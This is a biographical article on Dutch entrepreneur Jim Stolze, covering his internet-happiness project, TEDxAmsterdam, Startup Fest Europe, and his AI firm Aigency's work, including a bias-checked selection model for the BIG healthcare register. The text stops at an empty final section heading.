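# Jim Stolze: from Dutch internet entrepreneur and TEDxAmsterdam founder to AI educator

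## Education, early internet work and a month offline

Jim Stolze (born 1973) is a Dutch entrepreneur and author who worked in online media and founded TEDxAmsterdam, a local conference in the style of the American TED talks, before moving into artificial intelligence. A biographical note in the University of Amsterdam's *Alumni Week* (2026) credits him with AI projects for Heineken and the City of Amsterdam through his company Aigency, and with a free National AI Course that reached more than half a million people in the Benelux. He has spent much of his career explaining new technology to non-specialists, first the internet and later AI, and has publicly changed his mind about the internet.

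Stolze traces his interest in computers to 1985, when his father gave him a Commodore 64, a popular home computer. He told Dierickx (2021), in *Eureka! with Jim Stolze (author and entrepreneur)*, an interview for the Belgian data consultancy MultiMinds, that his father introduced it as a new sibling that could not do much but could learn. He spent many summers learning to program. *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds, mathematics and self-reference, was on the family bookshelf, and Stolze now regards it as a kind of bible for AI. The story suits an AI entrepreneur, which Stolze was when he told it, but nothing in it is improbable.

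Stolze studied at VU University Amsterdam and later took an MBA at the Lemniscaat Management School, according to his biography as a teacher at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that trains executives in new technologies. The course directory Coursalytics reproduces the biography on its *Jim Stolze* page.

Before the MBA he worked in media. According to Dierickx, he launched a free regional print magazine, founded an online advertising agency called Toscani, ran the web portal Startpagina and created the digital strategy of the news site Nu.nl. This list, which opens a friendly interview, has no dates and is probably based on Stolze's own account of his career, so it is a poor basis for a chronology.

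Startpagina was a volunteer-built page of links to other websites, with "daughter" pages on separate subjects. Dierickx calls it the biggest website in the Netherlands. When the publisher VNU bought the portal, the Dutch trade paper Computable counted about 600 daughter pages and reported a quarrel over money. VNU had paid each volunteer a fixed sum, and the volunteers wanted fifteen times as much. Their spokesman pointed out that they had no contracts and could take their pages down. The report is about the portal rather than Stolze and doesn't help date his time there, but it shows the kind of business he went on to run, one whose main asset was other people's unpaid work.

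### The Virtual Happiness Project

By late 2008 Stolze was leading the Virtual Happiness Project, which researched whether internet use makes people happier. He set out its aim in *Goodbye internet, goodbye email* (2008), a post for the technology blog The Next Web. He wanted to combine existing studies and theories about the internet and happiness into one conceptual model, and ideally to turn it into a manual for the "happy digital citizen".

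Stolze already hypothesized that exchanging messages online should make people happier, because humans are built to interact socially and messaging simulates that interaction. As drawbacks, he named information stress, the strain of facing more content than anyone can filter, and email, which he described as a monster that gets bigger every time you fight it.

Stolze gave a fuller version to Mollman (2009), in *Can happiness be found online?*, an article for CNN. He called the internet a "new global campfire", a place to argue, laugh, learn and turn strangers into friends. His project linked this to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety at the bottom to self-fulfilment at the top. The idea was that blogs and social networks could meet the needs in the middle, for belonging and esteem. Stolze thought attitude was decisive, and that people who feel they rule the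 web are happier than people who feel it rules them. That may well be true, but people who feel in control of their lives generally might also say they feel in control of the web, and be happier for reasons unrelated to it.

The project also drew on a study of about 18,000 people in 25 European countries. The Next Web's *Don’t take your Blackberry into the bedroom* (2009) prints the text of a talk in which Stolze said the study found that internet users were happier than non-users. He took this to mean that the benefits of the internet make up for its disadvantages.

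That does not follow, because a survey of this kind shows only that two things occur together, which can happen without the internet making anyone happier. Cheerful, sociable people may go online sooner because they have more friends to write to. Something else may also produce both happiness and internet use. Money is the obvious candidate, since in the 2000s it bought computers and connections as well as other comforts.

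Invented figures show how large the illusion can be. Suppose 80 of 100 well-off people and 20 of 100 poor people are online. Suppose also that 80% of the well-off and 40% of the poor are happy whether or not they are online, so the internet has no effect on happiness. The 100 internet users then include 64 happy well-off people and 8 happy poor people, for a total of 72. The 100 non-users include 16 and 32, for a total of 48. In a survey, the share of happy people would be 24 percentage points higher among internet users, entirely because of income.

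The Next Web's *Jim Stolze “5 ways the internet can make us happier”* (2009), which covered a later delivery of the talk, repeated the finding and included a passing question about whether Stolze had taken GDP into account.

A year later, *The Information Dividend* (2010) partly answered the question. BCS, the British professional body for computing, published the report after commissioning the research from a think tank called the Trajectory Partnership. Time (2010) reported that the researchers used answers from 35,000 people around the world who took part in the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2007. People with internet access were more satisfied with their lives even when the analysis allowed for income, and women and people with low incomes or few qualifications seemed to gain most.

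The World Database of Happiness, an archive of happiness research at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes the analysis in its entry *Study BCS (2010)*. The analysis controlled for gender, age, education, income and the size of the respondent's town. The income control addresses the simple version of the money problem in the invented example. It does not fully address the reporter's version, which concerns GDP, because the entry lists no control for national wealth. The analysis also cannot rule out that happier people go online more.

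Michael Willmott, who wrote the study, told the press that IT makes people happier by giving them a sense of freedom and control. If so, the link between access and happiness should be weaker among people who feel equally in control. Yet the World Database of Happiness lists the sense of freedom and control among the extra variables that the study controlled for without affecting the link. Stolze similarly holds that happiness online depends on feeling in charge, but the BCS data support this idea less than the headlines suggested.

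### December 2008

An experiment is a better test of cause, and Stolze ran one on himself alone. Starting on 1 December 2008, he went without the internet for a month, including email, Google, blogging and Twitter. He said he was curious about what he would miss and what he would be glad to be rid of. Anyone who wanted to reach him could send a postcard.

He kept a paper diary, which he wrote up in The Next Web's *Back in the digital jungle* (2009). The first week was exciting, and people who had heard about the experiment phoned and sent handwritten letters. But he compared the missing connection to phantom limb pain. After every paragraph he wrote, his left hand reached for the keys that switch between windows, to check for new email. With no email to check, he went to get coffee instead. At first, he still seemed to be looking for excuses to interrupt himself.

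In the second week the attention stopped and he was lonely. He missed the stream of news and his friends on Twitter. Small jobs became very slow. Looking up a telephone number was a chore, and he printed documents and drove for two hours to deliver them the same day.

He later talked about the third week, when he felt great peace of mind, had "tons of energy" and thought he had never been more productive. His conversations went deeper. He told his TED audience that he wrote half a book in this period. In the fourth week he missed the internet badly but did not want to lose the quiet. He concluded that life without the internet is miserable and life without email is a blessing.

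The experiment is weak evidence about happiness in general, because Stolze chose it, announced it to his readers and judged the outcome himself, with a book to finish and a talk to give. Much of his pleasure in the first week came from the novelty, and his misery in the second came partly from being the only person offline among people who had organized their lives around being online. The diary is more convincing when it shows that he took about three weeks to stop interrupting himself, and that he then valued being without email rather than being without the web. A survey that divides people into users and non-users cannot detect that distinction.

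Stolze took the experience to TED University, a part of the TED conference in Long Beach, California, in February 2009. TED is a US non-profit that runs conferences of short talks and publishes them online. He offered the audience five ways in which the internet could make them happier:

1. Do not take your BlackBerry or iPhone into the bedroom.
2. Accept that there is more information than you can possibly look at. A search for the word "information" gave over three billion results, so look at three pages of them at most, and if the answer is not there, your question is not clear enough.
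3. People are better than machines. Thousands of others have had the same question before you, so rely on "social filters" such as Twitter or the bookmark-sharing site Delicious.
4. Know when to go online and when to go offline. Digital contact should lead to real contact and not replace it; the best emails, he said, are the ones that propose lunch.
5. Charge one cent for every email sent.

The fifth proposal, a charge of one cent per email, was the only one that individuals could not carry out themselves. Stolze expected the charge to make people think before pressing "reply to all" and to save an hour and a half of productive time a day, though he gave no source for that figure. A household that sent 20 emails a day would pay 20 cents a day. A spammer who sent 100 million messages would pay a million dollars, which would be ruinous because very few recipients buy anything.

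The five are sensible advice from a man who had just spent a month without email, but none comes from the European survey, which did not cover phones in bedrooms. Later research lends some support to their general message. *Does the internet make us happier?*, a synthesis of findings in the World Database of Happiness, reports that people with internet access tend to be happier, but that those who spend more time online are often less happy. Heavier use goes with lower happiness among teenagers and young adults in particular, whereas people over 65 benefit from having access. These are mostly correlations again, and it may be that unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Still, they fit Stolze's view that how people use the internet matters more than whether they have it.

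The sources disagree slightly on the dates. Dierickx puts both the end of the MBA and the thesis, on digitalisation and wellbeing, in 2007. The thesis Stolze describes in that interview sounds very much like the Virtual Happiness Project, including the European survey in which people with an internet connection were happier. But in November 2008 he wrote that he had been studying the project's subject for the past few months, and in February 2009 Mollman reported that the final version had not yet come out. Perhaps the project continued an earlier thesis. More likely, the interview has the year slightly wrong. The interviewer supplied the date and Stolze did not correct it, so the posts from 2008 and 2009 are the safer guide.

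### Two books and a change of mind

During his month offline, Stolze worked on *How to Survive Your Inbox*, a Dutch-language book about coping with email. In his second book, *Uitverkocht!* ("Sold Out!"), Stolze (2011) argued that business had moved from a product economy to an attention economy, in which companies compete for people's scarce attention. He wrote that globalisation means someone rebuilds a company's factories elsewhere every day at half the cost, that knowledge belongs to everyone, and that modern consumers already own everything and want at most a little more time. He therefore argued that a company can stand out only by the attention it gives and earns.

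According to Stolze, companies in the television age could buy attention by the second or the millimetre. Marketers used a formula called AIDA, which led the customer from attraction through interest and desire to action. Stolze replaced it with ADHD, a pun in which AD stood for *aandacht*, the Dutch word for attention, and HD for "hyperdistribution". He used the second term for the speed at which people pass things on through Twitter, Facebook and Hyves, then a Dutch social network. He thought companies spent about 80% of their marketing budgets on strangers and should instead spend 80% on existing customers, who would spread the story for them.

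In the usual model of a business, the inputs are products and a market, and transactions turn them into profit, which managers measure as return on investment. Stolze added a second output, "return on attention", and used T-Mobile as his example. A son of the comedian Youp van 't Hek felt that the company's helpdesk had treated him badly. His complaint spread through Twitter and the newspaper *NRC*, and other dissatisfied customers joined in. People warned each other off T-Mobile, which shrank its market, one of the inputs in the model. The case illustrates well how reputation affects sales, but it is weaker evidence of a new economy because few dissatisfied customers have a famous father.

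In *Uitverkocht!*, Stolze also cited Startpagina, which by then had some 1,900 daughter pages under its brand, as an example of "brand participation", in which a company lets outsiders build something under its name, much as in a franchise. His other example was TEDx, through which he had brought the TED format to Amsterdam. He believed that you get back what you give away, though volunteers had wanted fifteen times VNU's payment.

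Ten years later he was much less positive about the platforms he had recommended. He told Dierickx that people give social media companies their data instead of money, and that Facebook's and Twitter's algorithms are designed to hold attention because more time on the site brings in more advertising revenue. People like what they agree with but read what makes them angry, he said, so the algorithms stir up anger. He saw disinformation, manipulation and polarisation as symptoms of this business model, and expected them to get worse until it changed.

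This undercuts a good deal of what he had said before. His third rule at TED had been to trust Twitter over machines, on the assumption that friends would do the filtering. *Uitverkocht!* had treated bought attention as a relic of television, while the social networks were building large businesses on selling it. The Virtual Happiness Project had focused far more on the quantity of information than on whether it was true. Stolze conceded that last point, calling disinformation "a perverse form of overload" that had been coming. He had thought the internet would set people free and democratise the world. In 2021 he still described himself as a tech optimist, but said he had been "a bit of an internet hippy" in those days and that his conclusions may have been a bit naive.

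## TEDxAmsterdam and the events that followed

Stolze's talk in Long Beach was well timed, because in 2009 TED began to license its format to outsiders through a programme called TEDx, where the x means "independently organised event". Stolze took out a licence for Amsterdam, and on 20 November 2009 he and a team of volunteers staged the first TEDx event in the Netherlands, according to iF Design's *TEDxAmsterdam 2009* (2010), a design showcase's entry on the event's book.

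### The licence

A TEDx licence allows one person to hold one event in one city within a year. Under TED's rules in 2024 (those of 2009 may have differed), the licensee must live in the city and be the main organiser. The licensee must apply again to hold a second edition and cannot transfer the licence, so a successor must apply for a new one. A licensee who stops must give up the event's web address and social media accounts.

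TEDx talks last less than 18 minutes, usually with one speaker on stage, and there are no panels or audience questions. The programme must cover several disciplines. Speakers get no fee and may not advertise their own companies. Licensees can sell tickets and recruit sponsors, but they cannot make a profit, and sponsors may not speak or influence the programme. TED capped ticket prices for the community tiers of licence at $100, but the limit had risen to $150 by the time of *Standard event*, a later TED guide for organisers. After the event, the licensee uploads recordings of the talks, and speakers sign a release that lets TED edit and distribute them.

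TED gets thousands of talks and a presence in cities where it has no staff. Local volunteers raise the money and do the work, and in return they get to use a famous name. This is the "brand participation" that Stolze praised in *Uitverkocht!*.

A TEDx event can have at most 100 guests unless the licensee has attended a qualifying TED conference in person. If that rule already applied in 2009, Stolze's trip to Long Beach also allowed him to fill a theatre.

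### The first edition

The first TEDxAmsterdam took place at the Royal Tropical Institute, under the theme "Breakthrough". *TEDxAmsterdam 2009*, Sittingo's list of the talks, includes 29 speakers and performers. Frans Timmermans, then the Dutch minister for European affairs, opened the day by urging people to face their fears, with the film pirate Jack Sparrow as his model. Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, defined technology as anything useful that a mind invents, including the rule of law as well as hammers. The Danish architect Bjarke Ingels showed buildings that block the wind and collect solar energy. Mark Kamau, who had made his way out of the slums of Kenya, got a standing ovation for arguing that Africa needs "intelligent engagement" more than aid. The entomologist Marcel Dicke argued that everyone should eat insects.

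This was the mixture that TED asks for, but some of it would probably break TED's current rules, which call for scientific claims to be based on data that experts have scrutinised. For example, Wubbo Ockels, a former astronaut, told the audience that human brains create time to make sense of gravity, and that the speed of light is constant because we made it so.

About 14,000 people watched online, and groups in 30 places around the country watched together and added their own talks and discussions, according to Mediamatic's *TEDxAmsterdam 2010* (2010). The figures probably came from the organisers, since the page announced the next edition and invited schools and companies that wanted to host a viewing to email Stolze. They also don't show how long people watched, so someone who watched for two minutes may count the same as someone who stayed all day. Even so, the stream clearly reached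 far more people than the institute could seat.

The design studio SILO liked TED, joined the team, and proposed and designed a book about the event. The book won gold at the European Design Awards in 2010. Much of TEDxAmsterdam seems to have been made by people who offered their work because they were fans.

### What "founder" means here

Marian Spier, a lecturer in Amsterdam, joined in the same way. She had discussed TED in her lectures, and when Stolze said he wanted to organise TEDxAmsterdam, she emailed him to say she wanted to be involved. She told Breek (2011) that students had helped with most of the work in the first year. The interview, *TEDx Amsterdam*, was for a University of Amsterdam student blog and took place a few weeks before the third edition.

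By 2011 TEDxAmsterdam had a board of four, three of whom Spier identified. Stolze held the licence, Monique van Dusseldorp ran the programme, and Spier ran communication. The fourth may have been Paul Rispens, whom TED (2010) had listed as treasurer a year earlier. The same list included a head of production, someone responsible for the live stream and four bloggers. About 100 volunteers worked in teams such as video, sponsors and publicity. A "brain trust" of professors, entrepreneurs and artists helped choose the theme. Sponsors provided all the money.

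Stolze started TEDxAmsterdam but left the programme and the publicity largely to others. He had the idea, obtained the licence from TED and attracted people who were good at the rest. He did not own the event as a founder usually owns a company, since he held only a licence that expired every year. He also hosted several editions, according to The Next Speaker, an agency that takes bookings for him. His years in online media probably helped too, because the event's media partners included Nu.nl, the news site whose digital strategy he had once created.

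Breek suggested to Spier that people might consider TEDx an elite event. She answered that the organisers would like thousands of guests but could not afford it, so they looked for diversity in a small audience. They invited students as well as professors, and people from entertainment, technology, design and development. But she added that they wanted to mix "especially influential people", who would then influence their society.

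That concedes much of the charge, because a professor and a television producer are both likely to be well educated and well connected, even though they work in different sectors. The free stream is a better answer, because anyone could watch it. But people who watched at a school in another town did not get to meet the people in the theatre, and Stolze came to regard meeting people as the whole point.

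Spier also wanted the event to lead to action. The organisers had started a project called "ideas worth doing", a play on TED's slogan "ideas worth spreading", to help people carry out their ideas. It was to end in an award judged by a journalist from the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, a young speaker and Stolze. Spier wanted a "trend" rather than a "hype", and she seems to have got one. Five years after the first edition, TEDxAmsterdam was the most famous TEDx in the country, according to Cultureel Persbureau's *Just the baddest speakers made TEDx Amsterdam a fest* (2014). The reviewer welcomed TED's revival of the speech, but credited three "anti-speakers", including the tattoo artist Henk Schiffmacher, for that year's fun.

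It is unclear when Stolze handed the event over. One biographical account credits him and his team with ten editions. The sixth was in 2014, so ten annual editions would run to 2018. TED still listed him as organiser of TEDxAmsterdamLive in October 2014, but that was a separate event where people watched a TED conference on a screen. The TEDxAmsterdam Foundation now organises TEDxAmsterdam, and its *TEDxAmsterdam 2025* (2025) advertised an evening of talks on the theme "Amsterdam Reimagined".

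### Doha and Ideas from Europe

In 2009, TED chose Stolze as one of twelve senior ambassadors worldwide, according to his Singularity University biography on Coursalytics. The biography also credits him with an "instrumental role" in dozens of TEDx events across Europe, which could mean anything from running an event to advising its organisers.

In 2012, by the same account, he moved to the Middle East to help set up an organisation that would further TED's mission. He spent about five months in Doha, Qatar. Doha Film Institute's *TED announces Doha to Host 700 “Global Thinkers” for Inaugural TEDxWorldWideWorkshop* (2011) describes the plan for the main event there. TED and the institute, a cultural organisation, would build a local team and bring together 700 members of the TEDx community to compare methods and plan new events.

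This became the first TEDxSummit, in April 2012. By then volunteers had held nearly 3,500 TEDx events in more than 125 countries, and the summit was the first time their worldwide community met in person. The Doha Film Institute expected more than 600 organisers (*TED Announces Speakers For First Ever TEDxSummit in Doha*, 2012). The opening night was held in an amphitheatre and was open to the public. Al Jazeera was the host broadcaster, and the speakers included the Swedish data presenter Hans Rosling. Bruno Giussani, TED's European director, curated it. He had presented the TEDx programme on stage at the first TEDxAmsterdam, so he and Stolze already knew each other's work.

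Stolze is credited as executive producer of the opening night. The institute did not mention him in either announcement, which is fairly normal for a producer, so biographical notes are the only evidence for what he did there.

After his return he advised the European Commission on entrepreneurship and worked with it on Ideas from Europe, a programme that gave entrepreneurs from the member states a stage to explain how their ideas could benefit society. The programme used TED's name and format. Stolze hosted the Dutch edition, called TEDxBinnenhof after the seat of the Dutch parliament in The Hague, according to The Next Speaker. In Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2016), a letter to parliament, the economics minister Henk Kamp praised it as an example of policy in which the state works closely with others. TED would perhaps not have wanted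 this praise, since it now forbids licensees to present a TEDx event as another organisation's offering.

Stolze's work on the programme dates from 2015, but Kamp (2017), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, wrote that it began under the Dutch presidency of the European Union, in the first half of 2016. Planning probably started in 2015 and the main event followed in 2016. Kamp described the programme's aim as helping startups grow internationally by connecting their founders with useful contacts. The programme continued after the Dutch presidency. Malta had just chosen its entry, a company that taught children basic programming, and the EU's research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, had cited the programme as an example to other governments. Kamp did not name any startup that had grown because of it.

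### Startup Fest Europe

The largest of these ventures was Startup Fest Europe, a week of events for young technology companies in May 2016. It came out of StartupDelta, which the Dutch government launched in January 2015 to promote startups. StartupDelta's envoy was Neelie Kroes, a former vice-president of the European Commission. Early in 2015, Prince Constantijn, a brother of the Dutch king, asked 75 leaders of the Dutch startup world how to attract foreign startups and investors. According to Security Delta's *Startup Fest*, they agreed almost unanimously that the country needed a European startup event.

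Kroes and Constantijn took the idea to Stolze. He explained his thinking in *The Catalyst for Change*, a friendly interview that Spaces, an office-rental company supporting the festival, published a few days before it began. He said events matter because they give people a sense of urgency and push them to act, and are not that important in themselves. He called an event "just an excuse" to get remarkable people into one room and let them create new things, a view he traced to TEDx.

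He therefore planned more than 32 events around the country instead of one conference. Regional groups picked themes that suited them, such as water technology in Leeuwarden, energy in Amsterdam and high tech in Enschede. Stolze's own team, with people from TEDx and StartupDelta, helped them find speakers and publicity and gave them an app. Google, Deloitte, Ziggo, Rabobank and Shell provided financial support. He was proud that Chris Anderson (the former editor of *Wired*, not the head of TED) was skipping Amsterdam to speak in Enschede. He called the regional groups the true heroes.

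Startup Fest clearly borrowed from TEDx, since local organisers again did most of the work under a shared name. But it dropped TEDx's bans on single-subject events and on speakers who promote their businesses. Startup Fest existed so that people in one industry could do business.

The final programme had more than 30 events in 14 cities over five days, according to EACCNY's *Alphabet’s Eric Schmidt and Apple’s Tim Cook take the stage* (2016). Tim Cook of Apple and Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, both spoke at the opening in Amsterdam, though not on stage together, according to The Star's *Google ex-boss Schmidt reveals he has an iPhone* (2016). Travis Kalanick of Uber also spoke. Kroes had personally invited Cook and Kalanick while visiting San Francisco with the prime minister, Mark Rutte, according to MacRumors (2016). Schmidt complained about European rules and said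 that 95% of the investments by Google's venture fund still went to other continents, according to StartupJuncture's *Startup Fest Europe Day 1*.

Stolze had called the opening a starter and the regional events the main course. StartupJuncture's *Startup Fest Europe Day 2* (2016) is the best independent account of those events. At a dinner in Delft, 50 technology startups met companies such as Shell, Philips and Airbus and made more than 70 deals, including a 100,000 investment by Microsoft in one startup. In Wageningen, 150 food and farming startups met nearly 100 investors. Computable reported that thousands of students came to Campus Party, a five-day technology gathering in Utrecht that was part of the festival.

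The 70 deals were probably less impressive than they sound. That is nearly three deals for every two startups in one evening, and few companies negotiate a serious contract over dinner, so most were presumably agreements to meet again or try something out. Of the two winners of the pitching competition in Wageningen, one was still looking for €500,000 and the other hoped to close an investment within four to six months.

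StartupDelta had more time to find out what came of such meetings, but its later review of its work gave no total for the investments or contracts that followed from the festivals. It reported that the Netherlands was 19th in a world ranking of startup regions, the same place as in 2016, when Kamp had set a goal of reaching the top five by 2020. One week of events could hardly have changed the ranking. But Stolze wanted people to act after they met, and there is much less evidence of what they did next than of the meetings themselves.

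The festival also had a critic in parliament. In *Motie van het lid Verhoeven*, from October 2016, Verhoeven (2016) objected that the state was competing directly with startup conferences that entrepreneurs organised without taxpayers' money, and asked the government to stop. He had a point, since a private organiser can find sponsors but cannot invite speakers while travelling with the prime minister. But StartupJuncture counted The Next Web's conference among the week's events, so at least one private competitor shared in the attention. StartupDelta later organised more festivals under Constantijn, who had succeeded Kroes as envoy.

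## Aigency, the AI company

When Tim Cook spoke at Startup Fest in May 2016, Stolze was already setting up an AI company. The idea came from a visit to Silicon Valley, but his accounts of it differ. He told Dierickx that he went in 2014, saw behind the scenes at Google, which was researching self-driving cars, and had not realized AI was so advanced. I amsterdam's *Aigency*, an interview for the city's promotional website, dates the trip to 2015 and gives the destination as Singularity University. He may have gone twice or misremembered the year.

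AI was not entirely new to him. He had tried to write a chatbot on his Commodore 64 as a child and had studied applied linguistics at university. He came home "a different man" and started a book about how companies could take advantage of the coming revolution. He then decided to start a company instead of writing about it, but eventually did both.

The founding date is also slightly uncertain. Stolze says he started setting up Aigency in 2015, while Computable and a company profile on the financial site Zonebourse both give 2016. Aigency launched publicly in December 2016. Most likely he began the work in 2015 and founded the company in 2016.

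Stolze had two co-founders. Michiel Berger, an astrophysicist by training, was chief technology officer. Eiso Vaandrager, who ran operations, was an entrepreneur with experience in clean technology, robotics, virtual reality and blockchain.

### Matching data with models

Stolze wanted Aigency to bring together AI startups and large companies that had the data those startups needed. Developers give a machine-learning program many examples, and it adjusts itself until its answers fit them. A startup with a clever method for reading invoices, for example, needs thousands of invoices that it does not have, while a large company has the invoices but often nobody who can build the software.

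Tech.eu's *Amsterdam’s Aigency launches recruitment agency for AI tools* (2016) describes how Aigency was supposed to work. The company advised a client on the available technology and usually proposed a combination of products. It then drew up a "smart contract", an agreement written as a program on a blockchain, specifying which "intelligent agent" would use which data, and for how long. The client paid for each use, and Aigency kept a commission of 10% to 20%. Aigency did not own the software, but it handled privacy, security and compliance.

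That last service was probably worth more to clients than the blockchain. A big company cannot simply send its customer records to a small startup, and an intermediary that has already solved the legal problems for one client can reuse much of the work for the next. But a model retains what it has learned from the data even after a contract ends the startup's access to them, so client and developer would still have to agree on who could use the model.

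It was also hard to cover costs from the commission. Suppose Aigency needed €300,000 a year for salaries and rent. At a commission of 15%, its clients would have to spend €2 million a year on other people's software. At its launch, Aigency was talking to about a dozen startups and had three customers, each of which would have had to spend nearly €700,000 a year.

Aigency called itself the "iTunes for AI". The slogan was good, but the comparison was poor because iTunes sold every buyer the same finished song, while a model that learns from a company's own records needs new work for each client. The more of this work a model needs, the less the intermediary resembles a shop.

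Aigency seems to have moved in that direction. By about 2019 it had a network of around 115 active AI specialists who developed applications for its clients, according to I amsterdam. Stolze said that AI startups usually made their money from consultancy or training, "but we like to build stuff". The Zonebourse profile lists machine learning model design, AI strategy and model maintenance, but no shop or blockchain.

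### The Science Park

To find specialists, Stolze rented an office in the Startup Village at Amsterdam Science Park, close to people who studied mathematics and computing. He says he started by buying thousands of beers. He held regular parties with talks by people such as Siraj Raval, who explained AI on YouTube, and Tijmen Blankevoort of the startup Scyfer. The guests told him what they were working on, and "that started a conversation".

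This applied his theory of events from Startup Fest on a smaller scale, with a clearer commercial purpose. A recruitment agency needs to know who is good at what, and researchers will probably reveal more over a beer than on a form. The approach also suited Stolze because his main experience was in media and events, and he had an astrophysicist to handle the technology.

Heineken became the first client soon afterwards. Later clients included the City of Amsterdam and, according to The Next Speaker, the media company Talpa. At the start of 2018, Aigency opened an office in Canada to develop and sell AI applications on both continents.

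Aigency set up a machine learning system that helped Heineken's procurement department process invoices and other documents. Such work is a sensible place to start with AI because the same task recurs thousands of times, old documents can serve as examples, and an employee can correct a mistake before the company pays the wrong amount. The hours saved are also easy to measure. Stolze used the project to illustrate that AI can save a lot of money if there is a concrete business case, but he did not say how much Heineken saved.

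### Choosing whom to check

Stolze told I amsterdam that Aigency's biggest success so far was a model for the Dutch health ministry. He said it helped civil servants determine which medical professionals the ministry had to re-examine for their ability to keep practising.

Dutch healthcare professionals must periodically renew their entry in the BIG register, the official list of people allowed to practise. They declare that they meet the requirements, such as hours worked, but often do not have to prove it. The model selects some of them to send in evidence, which a staff member then assesses.

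The government publishes an unusually detailed description of the model. The Algorithm Register's *BIG re-registration selection model*, an entry last changed in June 2024, names Aigency as the external provider and describes a decision tree, which is a series of questions about an application, such as how many hours the applicant has worked in the past five years. Each answer leads to another question or to a result, either "select" or "do not select". The software uses past cases to determine which questions best separate applications that meet the requirements from those that do not.

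It offers the agency 16 trees to choose from. Each tree has a maximum of three, four, five or six questions in a row and a minimum of 100, 200, 300 or 400 applications in each final group. Three yes-or-no questions can sort people into at most 8 groups, and six into at most 64. More groups allow finer distinctions, but the groups have a minimum size because a group of five people might look risky by chance.

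A model like this can flag qualified people and miss unqualified ones. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 applicants do not meet the requirements. If staff check 1,000 people at random, they will find about 30 of the 300. If they check 1,000 people selected by a good model, they might find 120, four times as many. But 880 qualified people would still have to find old paperwork, and 180 unqualified people would be missed.

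The mistakes may also unfairly affect particular groups. The model does not use an applicant's age, gender or nationality, but other facts can stand in for them. In the Netherlands women work part-time more often than men, so a question about hours could lead the model to select more women. The data also include measures that apply abroad, which are presumably more common among people who have worked there. The agency therefore uses the sensitive characteristics outside the model to draw "bias graphs" showing whether a tree selects some groups more often. Staff can then choose the least biased tree, or one whose bias they can justify.

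Another danger is that the model's selections could reinforce themselves. If staff checked only the applicants the model selected, they would find problems only among those applicants, and the next tree would flag the same kind of applicant again. The agency avoids this by also checking a random sample and using the results to build new trees. The staff who assess the evidence do not know which sample an application came from, so the model's selection cannot influence them.

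These are good safeguards, and better than a general promise to keep a human involved. They would also make the model's accuracy easy to measure, since the agency could compare how often applicants fail in the two samples. The public entry describes how the model worked but doesn't include this comparison, so readers can't tell from it whether the model found more unqualified people than chance would.

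CIBG, the ministry's agency that runs the BIG register, has since replaced the model. The Algorithm Register's *BIG Re-registration Selection Model*, last changed in June 2026, describes a points system "developed in-house", in which certain characteristics earn points under criteria the agency has set in advance. Applications that score above a maximum always go to staff, and below that maximum a higher score means a higher chance of selection. The new system keeps the random sample and the blind assessment but drops the learned tree, and its description no longer names Aigency. It is the only model the Algorithm Register lists for CIBG.

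The agency gives no reason for the change. It may have wanted a system it could maintain without a supplier, or the tree may have done little better than a list of sensible criteria. Stolze was already calling the project a success around 2019, but the 2024 entry gives March 2022 as the model's start date. The newer entry gives May 2013, before Aigency existed. If the points system began then, the agency tried machine learning and then went back to its old method. The date could equally refer to the checks in general.

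### Poor data and stranded pilots

In 2021 Stolze told Dierickx that many companies still had a lot of work to do on their data. He said a company that could not move data from one place to another should fix that before "tinkering with AI". It could then link the data and see whether a layer of intelligence would add anything. He said the main problems were quite often the quality of the data and the rules for managing it.

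This is a problem for Aigency's original plan, which assumed that big companies had the data and lacked only the models. Many evidently had data but had never organized it for use.

The other common mistake, he said, was to treat AI as an end in itself. Most AI concepts get stuck at the proof of concept, a trial that shows something can work. A trial can succeed on a few hundred tidy examples picked by hand, but daily use requires a connection to the company's other systems, someone to fix the model when it fails, and a manager who will pay for both. The manager is much easier to convince if the company knew from the start what it wanted to achieve.

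Stolze advised new AI startups to find a niche and solve one problem in a field they know well. He named Pacmed, another Amsterdam startup, as an innovator in AI. Aigency had done nearly the opposite, with clients in beer, media and government. That experience probably improved his advice, since he had seen how much work it takes to learn a new industry for every project.

### "Algorithmization"

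Stolze's third book, *Algoritmisering, wen er maar aan!* ("Algorithmization, get used to it!"), is either the one he had put aside or another on the same subject. The Next Speaker dates it to 2019 and says it spent more than a year in the top ten of management books. Stolze starts with a simple definition of an algorithm as a step-by-step procedure for getting something done. One example is the seven algorithms his son learned at school to solve a Rubik's cube, which he could do in 66 seconds. Another is an omelette recipe, in which the eggs and tomatoes are the data.

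His example of a stupid algorithm is trying every code on a suitcase lock. His other son had changed the three-digit code and forgotten it. Stolze worked out that borrowing a master key from a shop in town would take at least 40 minutes, while trying every code would take 27 at most, so he went through the codes until he found the right one, 577. Computers are good at brute force because they do not get bored. The book is less reliable as history, dating Ada Lovelace's algorithm for Charles Babbage's calculating machine to 1892, forty years after her death.

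The title refers to what should happen after a company goes digital. Stolze makes fun of firms that announce a "digital transformation" because customers can now cancel with an online form instead of a letter. In his scheme, digital processes produce data, and analysis turns the data into information. Machine learning then finds patterns that make a new service possible.

Free Record Shop, a Dutch chain, switched from LPs to CDs but still went out of business. Spotify streamed music, recorded who listened to what, and used that data to build Discover Weekly, a playlist of unfamiliar songs that each listener will probably like. Stolze sees this as showing that data can be the product itself, not just a by-product. He asks readers what the Discover Weekly of their industry would be.

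The question is useful, but the Spotify example overstates the case for algorithmization. Stolze says an extra customer costs very little compared with the revenue, but Spotify has to pay for the music that customer plays. He also says algorithmization is why he happily pays €19 a month. But he adds that the subscription gives his two teenagers all the music in the world without spoiling his playlist, and many parents would pay for that even without machine learning.

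He acknowledges the risks. A listener who clicks once on a song by the Dutch folk singer André Hazes might get nothing else for years, and someone could use similar methods to influence an election. A chapter called "Avoid the black box" deals with bias and responsible AI. The decision tree for the health ministry fits that title because an official can follow its questions one by one, which is much harder with a large neural network.

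Stolze was still using the word in 2022, but with a darker example. In MultiMinds' *Jim Stolze and Nicolas Lierman in conversation* (2022), he described Amazon, whose software could dismiss workers without a supervisor's input, as "a company that has become an algorithm". He thought this was a very bad development, and said that algorithms should support people and that humans must stay in the loop.

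### The sale

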